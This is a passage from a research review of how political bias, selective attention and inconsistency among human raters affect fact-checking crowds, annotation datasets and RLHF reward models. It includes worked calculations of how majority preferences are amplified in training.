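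An earlier, smaller study had a similar result. Allen, Martel and Rand, in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other*, had professionals evaluate 57 posts that Birdwatch volunteers had flagged. MIT Sloan reports that in 86% of cases, at least one professional also found the post misleading. This is a lenient test, because only one of several professionals had to agree with the volunteers.

Martel's team also ran a survey in which 2,380 Americans saw the same 80 headlines and flagged any they thought were false. In this survey, whether a headline was true affected flagging more than which side it favored. Compared with a false headline that favored the other side, the odds of flagging were about four-fifths as high for a false headline that favored the person's own side and about one-fifth as high for a true headline that favored the other side. We calculated these ratios from the regression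 results.

The more politically motivated half of the participants wrote almost twice as many flags as the rest. A larger share of their flags went to opponents, yet 77% were on false headlines, compared with 61.5% for the less motivated half. The measure of motivation included political knowledge, which could explain the better accuracy, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers measured motivation only by dislike of the other party. On Birdwatch itself, people with more extreme politics were not clearly more or less accurate in their flags.

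### How partisan volunteers can still be accurate

Choosing an item and judging it are separate steps, and partisanship can affect the first much more than the second. Imagine 100 false posts, half from each party. A volunteer who flags 40 of the opponents' posts and 5 from their own side has flagged only false posts, but 89% of the flags are on opponents. Crowds that receive their items at random, like Allen's, can't choose selectively. They can look accurate while volunteers look partisan, even if both groups judge posts equally well.

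A developer has the same choice. Hired raters usually judge the pairs they receive, but chatbot users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down choose which answers to rate. Those users' labels could all be correct and still give a lopsided picture of which side makes false claims.

Selection can also unbalance a panel. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters supplied 80% of ratings and that the most active raters had the most polarized records. The ratings could therefore be unbalanced even though the volunteers as a whole were fairly balanced. When the researchers removed the ratings of the 10 most active people and reran the platform's algorithm, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes would no longer have been displayed.

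These polarized records don't show that active raters judged badly, because the researchers inferred each rater's politics from which notes the rater found helpful. A rater who approved only accurate notes would look like a committed Democrat if all those notes were on Republicans' posts. The researchers' results can therefore be consistent with Martel's.

Accuracy also depends on whose notes people choose to rate. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the platform made more mistakes when raters preferred to rate notes that shared their bias. When they preferred to rate notes from the other side, the platform hid fewer helpful notes and published fewer unhelpful ones. Selective rating can therefore improve a system if raters on both sides mostly scrutinize their opponents.

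Accurate flags don't help with posts that never receive a note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found no correction on 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the US midterm elections. Notes may be missing because of too few volunteers, slow ratings or the requirement for agreement across camps, so the figure is weak evidence of how well individual raters judge.

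### Divisions that party balance misses

Raters on the same panel may have more in common than party. Andreou and Sirivianos found that Community Notes raters also divide along a second line, largely independent of left and right. They interpret this division as a difference in trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. The division matters most for notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine and very little for notes about immigration.

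To check that the second dimension didn't just reflect those two topics, the researchers removed both from the data, estimated raters' positions from eight other topics, and predicted how the same people would rate the notes they had left out. The second dimension improved the predictions more than the first did. Raters seem to have a second outlook that applies across topics, though the researchers caution that it may not be the same as trust in institutions.

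Suppose a developer recruits equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from a website whose users mostly distrust health agencies. The panel's members may share the same mistakes about vaccines, and a majority vote would preserve those mistakes. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X displayed 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the notes it didn't display may have been unhelpful. But a note that both parties rate alike can still divide people sharply, so recruiting equally from both parties won't make a panel representative on every contested fact.

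### A disputed answer key

Most accuracy figures for crowds measure agreement with professional fact-checkers, whom many people don't trust to be neutral. Allen and colleagues cite a poll in which 70% of Republicans, and half of Americans overall, considered fact-checkers biased. *TILT CHECK* (Graham, 2026), an article on the conservative website NewsBusters, accuses the fact-checking organization PolitiFact of bias. The article is evidence that fact-checkers' neutrality is disputed, not that PolitiFact is biased.

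Several studies have looked for bias more systematically. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how PolitiFact and *The Washington Post* handled Donald Trump's statements while he was president. The two almost always agreed on whether a statement was true, and agreed moderately on how deceptive it was. The *Post* checked 77.4% of the statements that PolitiFact checked. *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* reached the conclusion in its title using data on how often fact-checkers examined each member of Congress between 2018 and 2021.

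These results are evidence against the idea that verdicts are arbitrary or that fact-checkers simply target Republicans, but they can't rule out a bias shared by the whole profession.

Community Notes uses a different standard, since a note needs support from people who usually disagree. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (2025) found that the program marked as misleading 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, so fact-checkers' bias can't easily explain this gap. But volunteers choose which posts to examine, and *Request a Note* (2025) found that even among posts for which users had requested a note, those by Republicans were more likely to get one. According to the paper, partisan selection may be part of the reason.

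Some people distrust the program too. In a survey reported in *Birdwatch* (2022), 78% of Democrats but only 48% of Republicans called its notes at least somewhat helpful.

The table-reading experiments avoid this dispute because arithmetic determines which answer is right. News articles are much closer to what a chatbot's raters judge, but when a crowd disagrees with professionals about an article, the crowd may be biased or may have noticed something the professionals missed.

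## What do annotation and preference datasets show about contested topics?

A rater judging a chatbot's answer has to work out what it says and then decide how good it is. Studies of text annotation test the first step, and datasets of preference pairs record the second. People's own politics has little effect on how they label what a political text says, unless the text is vague. People often disagree when choosing between chatbot answers, but mainly about length, format and what the user wanted. Researchers didn't design either kind of dataset to compare the same raters on contested and neutral questions, so neither can show whether rating quality is lower on contested topics.

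### Explicit and vague political statements

For *Whose truth is it anyway?* (2025), van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues showed short statements by political parties to about 2,000 people in the Netherlands in 2022 and about 2,000 in the United States in 2023. Participants had to decide whether the party was for a policy, against it, or taking no position. Some statements were explicit, such as Republicans saying that immigration should be made more difficult. Others only mentioned the subject, such as Republicans saying that many immigrants are crossing the border. Some participants saw the party's name and others saw an X in its place.

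Almost everyone read the explicit statements correctly. Across all the statements, the distance between a participant's politics and the party's made no practical difference to accuracy. In the Dutch study, each extra point of distance on an 11-point left-right scale changed accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

The results for vague statements were less clear. These statements express no position, but most participants read one into them, usually opposition. About 40% of Dutch participants whose politics were far from the party's answered correctly, compared with 30% of those close to it. In the US, accuracy fell by about 5 points with political distance from the party, but only under a looser scoring rule that accepted a reasonable guess about the party's position. The Dutch study was preregistered, but the looser rule and the American study were not. The two results also point in opposite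 directions, so they are weak evidence that polarization makes people misread vague statements.

Hiding the party's name reduced the share of participants who read a position into a vague statement from 85% to 80%, and raised accuracy by about 15 points. A participant who knows that Republicans want less immigration may report that knowledge instead of what the sentence says. People did something similar with the table about COVID-19 and dry coughs. According to the paper's introduction, better-informed people do this more, but the paper's tests of that hypothesis mostly didn't support it.

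Raters look much better in these results than in the table-reading experiments, probably because the explicit statements were easy. When a text has one obvious meaning, a rater's politics can have little effect on the label. Comparing two long answers about immigration is harder, and raters also have to decide which answer is better.

### Separating the rater from the text

Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, found that raters' political party had a small effect on their labels. They paid 398 people to label whether each of 2,050 statements from US news articles agreed that global warming is a serious concern, disagreed, or was neutral. Eight people labelled each statement. Agreement between raters, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (like kappa, 0 at chance and 1 when perfect), was between 0.54 and 0.64. In most disagreements, one person chose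 "neutral" and another chose "agree" or "disagree".

Luo and colleagues combined the labels using a statistical model. For each statement, the model estimates how likely a typical rater is to choose each of the three labels. For each rater, it estimates a lean toward some labels and how strongly that lean affects their choices. It can separate a statement's meaning from a rater's lean because every rater labelled at least 30 statements. Someone who keeps choosing "agree" when the other seven raters don't probably has a lean, so the model gives their "agree" labels less influence on its estimate of what the statement means.

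In a related analysis, Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other raters to choose "agree". If other raters chose it for 38% of statements, Republicans would choose it for about 40%. The effect of gender was nearly as large, with women 1.04 times as likely to choose it.

Republicans were slightly more likely to judge that a sentence expressed concern about global warming, even though they are less likely to share that concern. Luo and colleagues had expected this, because a moderate statement can sound alarmist to a skeptic. So the party effect also doesn't come from raters favoring statements they agree with.

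The model can only detect leans that differ between raters. If all eight people who labelled a statement were skeptics, it would treat their shared lean as part of the statement's meaning. A majority vote has the same problem when all the raters belong to one party.

Low agreement among raters is also a poor way for developers to find labels affected by the raters' party. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), a politically mixed group of raters labeled the subject of social media comments about COVID-19 vaccination, whether each comment indicated that someone was vaccinated, and whether it expressed regret. Party affected only the subject labels, which were also the ones raters agreed on most, with a kappa of 0.51 compared with 0.43 and 0.45 for the other two.

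### Predicting what the other side finds offensive

Raters can also try to set their own politics aside and predict how someone else would answer. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, analyzed labels for 2,338 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Raters had marked whether they found each comment offensive and predicted how people with other political loyalties would mark it.

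The table gives agreement as an alpha-type score. Where a group is paired with itself, the score measures how well its members agreed with each other about their own reactions. The other scores measure how well one group's predictions matched the target group's real reactions.

| | Democrats' reactions | Republicans' reactions | Independents' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
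| Republicans | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Independents | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Independents predicted Democrats' reactions about as well as Democrats agreed with each other. Democrats and Republicans were worse at predicting each other's reactions. Pandita and colleagues suggest that a developer with a small budget might hire slightly more independents, though they warn that independents may miss insults that only the targeted group would recognize.

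All of these scores are low, and the differences between them are small. The researchers warn against reading their p-values as ordinary significance tests. The clearer result is that people disagreed widely within each party. Democrats' agreement score was 0.18 with each other and 0.15 with everyone else, so a rater's party is a weak predictor of which comments they will find offensive.

The same paper shows a risk in cleaning data by agreement. The researchers scored raters on how well they agreed with others and removed those with the lowest scores. Agreement then rose, which was almost inevitable. In a second dataset, of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, 12 of the 17 raters they removed were Republicans, and agreement among the remaining Republicans rose from 0.19 to 0.31. Some of the 12 may have been careless, and others may have had an unusual but sincere view of what is offensive,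 but the score can't distinguish between the two.

### Ignorance can look like bias

A rater who gives a wrong label on a political question may not know the answer. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) had an annotator with a political science degree compare pairs of language model answers and choose the one that more accurately gave a Swiss party's view on an issue. The annotator also rated their own familiarity with the party's position. This task is close to what an RLHF rater does, but a rater can look up a party's position.

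The research team and the mayor of a Swiss city discussed 40 of these comparisons at length and agreed on reference labels. Agreement between the annotator's labels and the reference labels had a kappa of 0.55 overall. Kappa was 0.34 on issues where the annotator had a vague idea or no idea of the party's position, and 0.61 where the annotator was fairly sure or certain. With one annotator and only 40 reference labels, this difference could easily be chance.

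In many of the mismatches, one side picked a winner and the other called a tie. Excluding comparisons that either side called a tie raised kappa to 0.84.

A larger study of political opinions on Twitter, *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021), also found that confidence mattered. Two annotators almost always agreed when both were very confident about what a tweet's author thought, but agreed far less often when neither was very confident. Some of the low-confidence tweets were hard for anyone to label, such as ones that expressed conflicting views about lockdowns, so low confidence can mean that the rater lacks knowledge or that the text is unclear.

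The distinction matters because random guesses largely cancel out in a large dataset, but partisan errors often don't. Developers could ask raters how much they know about a subject, as Stammbach and colleagues did, and let them look things up or pass. But a committed partisan may be confident and still be wrong.

### Why raters disagree about chatbot answers

Most disagreement in preference datasets has little to do with politics. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers, mostly to prompts from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Excluding cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

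The researchers then read samples of these divided pairs and classified the causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
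| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse at all | 5% | 4% |
| What a chatbot can do | 4% | 4% |

The list has no category for politics, but some disagreements in the other categories could be political. For example, raters compared two answers to a prompt asking why Latinos are privileged. One answer said that Latinos, like everyone, can be both privileged and oppressed, and the other rejected the premise. Zhang and colleagues classified the raters' disagreement as one between two ways of refusing, but a rater's politics could easily affect which answer they preferred.

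The mix of prompts also affects the results. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection that Anthropic built to test for harmful answers, which may explain why disagreements over refusals were so much more common there. If only a few prompts in a general dataset are political, even severe political disagreement will hardly change the totals. The table is therefore good evidence about what divides raters on ordinary requests but weak evidence about political topics such as abortion.

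*SQuARe* (2023) is a Korean dataset focused on sensitive questions. Agreement among its annotators (alpha) was 0.45 on whether a question was sensitive, but only 0.30 on whether an answer was acceptable. One question asked whether the government should spend more to stimulate the economy. Some annotators called an answer recommending active spending in a downturn acceptable, others called it unacceptable, and others said it was impossible to decide.

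An alpha of 0.30 is low, but it is similar to the agreement found in ordinary preference data. Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The tasks, raters and statistics differ, so sensitive topics may still be harder to rate. But raters also agree poorly about chatbot answers in general, so low agreement on political answers doesn't show that politics caused it.

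The way developers collect labels also affects how much annotators disagree. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, labelled the same RLHF data several times, changing the annotators and whether they scored answers one at a time or chose between two. Very few items were ambiguous under all conditions. Whether an item divided annotators depended largely on who they were and what they had to do, so a developer can't treat "divisive" as a fixed property of a prompt.

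### Can a reward model tell when raters are divided?

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models did not reliably give two answers similar scores when people disagreed about them. They tested whether a small gap between the two scores was a sign of disagreement. When they compared a pair of answers that strongly divided raters with a pair on which raters agreed, the divided pair had the smaller gap 40% to 49% of the time. Guessing would identify the divided pair 50% of the time.

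The researchers had more success with a model that estimates two numbers for each answer: its average reward, and how widely raters' opinions of it vary. A pair looks divided when the averages are close and the variation is large:

division score = λ × (spread of A + spread of B) − |average of A − average of B|

Here λ sets how much the spreads count, and the researchers chose its value on separate data. This model identified the divided pair 62% of the time in MultiPref and 58% in HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicted how many raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% in HelpSteer2. Although the first version also learned about disagreement, it predicted which answer raters preferred as accurately as a standard reward model.

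That is an improvement, but the model still gets more than a third of these comparisons wrong. The researchers also used the second version to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a set of real user requests for testing chatbots. They read the 50 highest-scoring prompts and found that 21 involved a dispute over whether to answer or refuse, and another 8 were unclear requests. Nobody checked how well the method finds political disagreement.

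Language models that replace human raters have a similar weakness. On MultiPref, one such model picked a winner in 74% of the pairs on which people disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed, so using it instead of human raters would have hidden the disagreement.

### When the same rater changes the score

Raters disagree with one another, and a single rater may also give the same answer different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this using two ideas from public opinion research. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion, given perhaps to be cooperative. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random from one survey to the next. A constructed preference is a judgment that someone forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. It reflects something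 about the person's values, but those considerations may differ on another day or with another wording.

Both ideas, applied to raters, differ from partisan bias. A rater with no opinion about farm subsidies may still have to choose between two answers about them, and the label would be mostly noise whichever party the rater supports.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated in PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings, or in PluriHarms, which contains scores for how harmful prompts are. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

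Both figures call for caution. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt was the same but the two answers weren't identical, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. In a much wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs with the same similarity threshold, the rate was 54.9%.

In PluriHarms, the 673 pairs of ratings come from about 100 people and only seven pairs of prompts. In four of the seven, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful, so different scores were correct. The other three pairs asked for the same thing in different words. For these, a person's two scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. These are better estimates of inconsistency than 35.7%.

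The three equivalent pairs also allow a rare comparison of roughly the same raters on different subjects. Only 5% of people changed their score by more than 30 points on questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied, compared with 22% for finding weaknesses in an app and 24% for overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. This difference may not show that consistency depends on the topic, because almost everyone rated the Goldman Sachs questions as harmless. Their average scores of about 6 out of 100 left little room for inconsistency. None of the three subjects divides people by party, either.

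### Forty-four changed ratings

The strictest test used PRISM cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model that produced it were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater's score changed by at least 15 points, with an average change of 35. They sorted these cases by content and by the most likely explanation.

| Content | Cases | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 non-attitudes |
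| Factual questions | 8 | 7 non-attitudes, 1 constructed preference |
| Opinion or taste | 10 | 6 constructed preferences, 4 apparent misreadings |
| Ethics or politics | 4 | 3 constructed preferences, 1 real but unsettled view |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 4 constructed preferences |

One of the greetings, "Hello", got three very different scores from one rater. A rater scored an accurate answer to a factual question about burying a geocache 89 and then 15. On value-laden items, the researchers could usually see how someone might reach both scores. When a user asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, the chatbot declined to take a side, and a rater scored this answer 87 one time and 54 another. The rater may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

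The researchers classified only one case as a real but unsettled view, and it was about politics. A user wrote that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, and the chatbot agreed. One rater gave the reply scores of 63 and 85. The rater may have been unsure about the statement, or about whether a chatbot should agree with it.

The table can't show whether raters are less consistent about greetings than about politics. The researchers selected these cases because the score had changed, and the table doesn't include how many repeated items of each kind kept the same score. If PRISM had 180 repeated greetings and 8 repeated political items, the scores would have changed for 10% of the greetings and 50% of the political items. With other totals, greetings could have the higher rate.

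The method also partly determines the explanations. The researchers considered whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about each item and assumed that nobody could about a greeting, so changed scores for greetings were bound to look like non-attitudes. Careless use of the rating scale could explain some of them just as well. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. This makes carelessness less likely to be the full explanation but doesn't rule it out for any particular score.

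A rater's scores can change without changing the preference label. Someone who scores an answer 87 and later 54 may still prefer it to the alternative both times, which would leave the training data for most reward models unchanged.

### What happens without the inconsistent raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues also estimated how much inconsistent raters affect judgments of harm. PluriHarms raters scored many prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, the researchers calculated:

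inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from a random set of the rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores within a theme vary about as much as their scores in general. The half of raters with lower ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Leaving out the raters with high ratios changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

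This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the remaining raters were right. A rater who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme will have a higher ratio than one who gives them all 90, so the measure may favor people who find everything in a theme harmful. Removing any half of the raters would also change some verdicts. In simulations with five raters per prompt, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the researchers drew only from the more consistent half and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

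The researchers left open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would produce a better reward model. They also found that PluriHarms raters' political views did not predict their inconsistency, so a developer couldn't identify the unreliable raters by asking about their politics.

### The missing comparison

To test whether contested topics make feedback worse, researchers would need the same people to judge both neutral and contested preference pairs. None of these studies did that, and a search found no other study that did, though one may exist. The vaccine study comes closest because the same politically mixed raters did all three tasks, but every comment was about vaccination.

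Comparing rater agreement across topics requires using the same raters. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five annotators used the same guidelines to look for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 across batches of text, mainly because of which annotators had worked on each batch rather than what it contained. If a developer gave political prompts to one team and cooking prompts to another, a difference in agreement that large could come entirely from the teams.

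A fair test would also match the contested and neutral pairs by kind and difficulty. On the contested facts, the true answer would suit each rater's politics half the time, so that researchers could measure bias as well as accuracy. Raters would also rate some pairs again weeks later to measure consistency.

Most existing preference data can't replace this test because, as Xu and colleagues point out, major public datasets either have one rater per item or combine several raters' labels into one. Researchers could answer part of the question with PRISM by sorting all its repeated items by topic and counting both unchanged and changed scores. But PRISM may have too few political items for a firm answer, since only 4 of the 44 changed ratings were about ethics or politics.

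## What does a reward model learn from divided or one-sided raters?

No study has shown whether the same raters do worse on contested prompts than on neutral ones, but we can use the Bradley-Terry formula to work out what a reward model would learn if they did. When raters split, it learns a modest difference in score between the answers, and the next stage of training can turn that difference into a model that gives nearly the same answer every time. It also learns any political lean that most of the raters share. Several public reward models score left-leaning statements higher, but so do similar models trained without any rater preferences, so raters can't be the only cause.

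### How a 70:30 split becomes a fixed answer

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and a share p of raters prefers A. The reward model's average penalty is lowest when the probability it assigns to A equals p. Putting p into the Bradley-Terry formula and solving for the difference in rewards gives:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 50:50 split produces a reward gap of 0, and a 70:30 split produces a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85, so up to this point the reward model accurately reflects the split.

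The exaggeration happens in the last step of RLHF, where a number called beta sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / beta)

If beta is 0.1, a 70:30 split multiplies the odds of A by (7/3)^10, or about 4,800. The table shows the effect on a model that starts out writing A and B equally often.

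| Raters preferring A | Reward gap | Odds of A multiplied by | Model writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 50% of the time |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 | 98% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 4,800 | 99.98% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this result and put typical values of beta between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, the model would give the majority's answer 98% of the time on a 51:49 split.

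Real training may stop well short of this optimum, and a reward model rarely has enough labels on one prompt to learn exactly how raters split on it. The starting model also matters. If it writes B 10,000 times for every time it writes A, multiplying the odds of A by 4,800 still leaves B ahead by about two to one. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which training from a very lopsided starting model discards a minority's preference entirely.

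Whether the exaggeration does harm depends on why raters disagreed. If the 30% made mistakes on a factual question, the model ends up more accurate than its raters, much as a majority vote does. If they hold a different view of the death penalty, the model gives nearly everyone the majority's answer. Slocum's team proposes a modified penalty that lets developers control the variety of answers separately. One setting would reproduce the raters' 70:30 split, apart from the starting model's influence, but answers got worse at that setting, and an intermediate one worked best. On a factual question, a 70:30 split would also mean the model gave the wrong answer 30% of the time.

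### Random errors shrink the gap, but a shared bias moves it

Suppose careful raters would choose the better of two answers 90% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 2.2. If 40% of the labels are random instead, the better answer's share falls to 74% and the gap to about 1.05, but the better answer still scores higher. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that if raters' errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, the reward model still ranks answers by their average value to raters.

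When raters share a political bias, the reward model learns to give a bonus to answers that suit their side. If raters are right 70% of the time when the truth suits their politics and 61% when it doesn't, in line with the largest table-reading experiment, the reward model would score true answers above false ones by about 0.85 and 0.45, respectively. This is equivalent to adding 0.65 to an answer's reward for being true and 0.2 for suiting the raters' politics. With beta at 0.1, the trained model would still give the true answer about 99% of the time when the truth doesn't suit the raters.

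That small bonus matters more when the answers are otherwise equal. If two essays on gun control are equally well written, a bonus of 0.2 corresponds to a 55:45 split, and the model would produce the congenial essay 88% of the time. A mild bias that does almost no damage to answers about clear facts could therefore produce an obvious slant in answers about values.

Stronger bias can make the model wrong about facts too. If raters are right only 45% of the time when the truth is unwelcome to them, the trained model would give the true answer about 12% of the time. More labels from the same raters wouldn't help, for the same reason that enlarging a one-party panel doesn't.

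### One score for several groups

Divided raters can produce stranger results when there are more than two possible answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's data, such as the rater's politics. They prove that a reward model trained on choices affected by hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

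Suppose a prompt about gun control has three possible answers. One argues for stricter laws, one explains both sides clearly, and one covers both sides but rambles. Sixty percent of raters rank them in that order. The other 40% rank the clear answer first, the rambling one second, and the argument for stricter laws last.

| Answer | Against the partisan answer | Against the clear answer | Against the rambling answer | Borda count |
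|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Clear, both sides | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling, both sides | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The clear answer gets the highest reward even though most raters prefer the partisan one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of voting theory in machine learning, lists this as a known failure of Borda counting, in which the method can fail to pick an option that beats every other one head to head. Many people would welcome that result in this case. But if the developer had left out the rambling answer, the partisan one would have won, so including an answer that nobody wants can change which political answer the model learns to give.

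Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters could also gain by lying. If the 60% pretended to prefer the rambling answer to the clear one, the clear answer's count would fall to 40% and their favorite would win. The risk is probably greater with organized volunteers than with hired raters, who have less reason to care how the model turns out.

Preference pairs also leave out how much an answer matters to someone. In the researchers' example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. The students who need the money lose far more than the others gain. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit to users from pairwise choices alone.

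More labels can't solve the problem of mixed groups. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that a single Bradley-Terry model has an error on such data that no amount of training removes, and that the error grows as the groups' preferences move apart. Suppose half the raters choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. The best single prediction is 50%, which gives an average log loss of 0.69. A model that knew each rater's group could reduce that to 0.33.

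This error measures how badly the model predicts individual raters, and predicting them badly isn't always a fault. If A names the real winner of an election, the reward model should score it higher no matter how many raters object. On the death penalty, the same error means that the model's scores match neither side's preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a compromise of this kind in real preference data, although the division came from the instructions rather than from politics. Some of Anthropic's raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both sets without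 any marker of which set a label came from.

### Which way do existing reward models lean?

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. They then scored the statements with three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

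The lean varied widely by topic. For each topic, the table gives the average score of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning ones. We get this difference by adding the topic's effect to the overall effect in the paper's regression (−0.52).

| Topic | Right minus left |
|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 |
| Infrastructure | −1.08 |
| Gun control | −0.72 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 |
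| Healthcare | −0.54 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 |
| Immigration | −0.35 |
| Taxation | +0.13 |

The reversal on taxation is small enough to be due to chance. Taken at face value, the climate figure means that the reward models predict about 80% of raters would prefer the left-leaning statement.

Left-leaning raters favoring their own side wouldn't easily explain why the lean was three times as large on infrastructure as on immigration, which divides Americans far more bitterly. On climate change, some of the right-leaning statements may also have been less accurate, in which case their lower scores aren't necessarily bias. A language model wrote the statements for both sides, and it may have written the left-leaning ones better.

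*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions and found the best match with people from the South who had less formal education. This seems to conflict with a left lean. Elle and Fulay's team both tested reward models from the UltraRM and OpenAssistant projects, so the difference probably comes from what they measured. Fulay's team looked at which of two statements scored higher, while Elle looked at whether a model's scores were spread over the answer options in the same way as a group's answers. A reward model that scores all the options about equally will resemble a group whose members disagree with each other, whatever their politics. Elle's result therefore doesn't refute the left lean, but it is a reason not to assume that reward models share a typical Democrat's opinions.

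### A lean that raters didn't create

Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models on true and false statements instead of rater preferences. They used four datasets, covering school science, facts from Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit false answers, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods. They trained models of three sizes on each dataset, and 11 of the 12 combinations leaned left.

The researchers tested two simple explanations. The first was that the datasets contained political items, but these made up only about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the researchers removed them before training. The second was that false statements and right-leaning statements might share a style, such as using more words like "not". A crude model that used only sequences of up to three words showed a similar lean on the obvious facts but not on the other three datasets, so style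 explains little of the result.

The truth-trained models do not seem to lean left simply because left-leaning statements are true more often. If that were the reason, we would expect the largest lean on topics where one side disputes established science, such as climate change. The models leaned left by only 0.07 on climate change, but by 0.23 on labor unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. On the death penalty, they leaned right by 0.15.

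**Pretraining text.** Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it starts with the associations that model learned from its training text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every possible one-word answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love". The same developer had used the same preference data to build another on Meta's Llama, which gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom".

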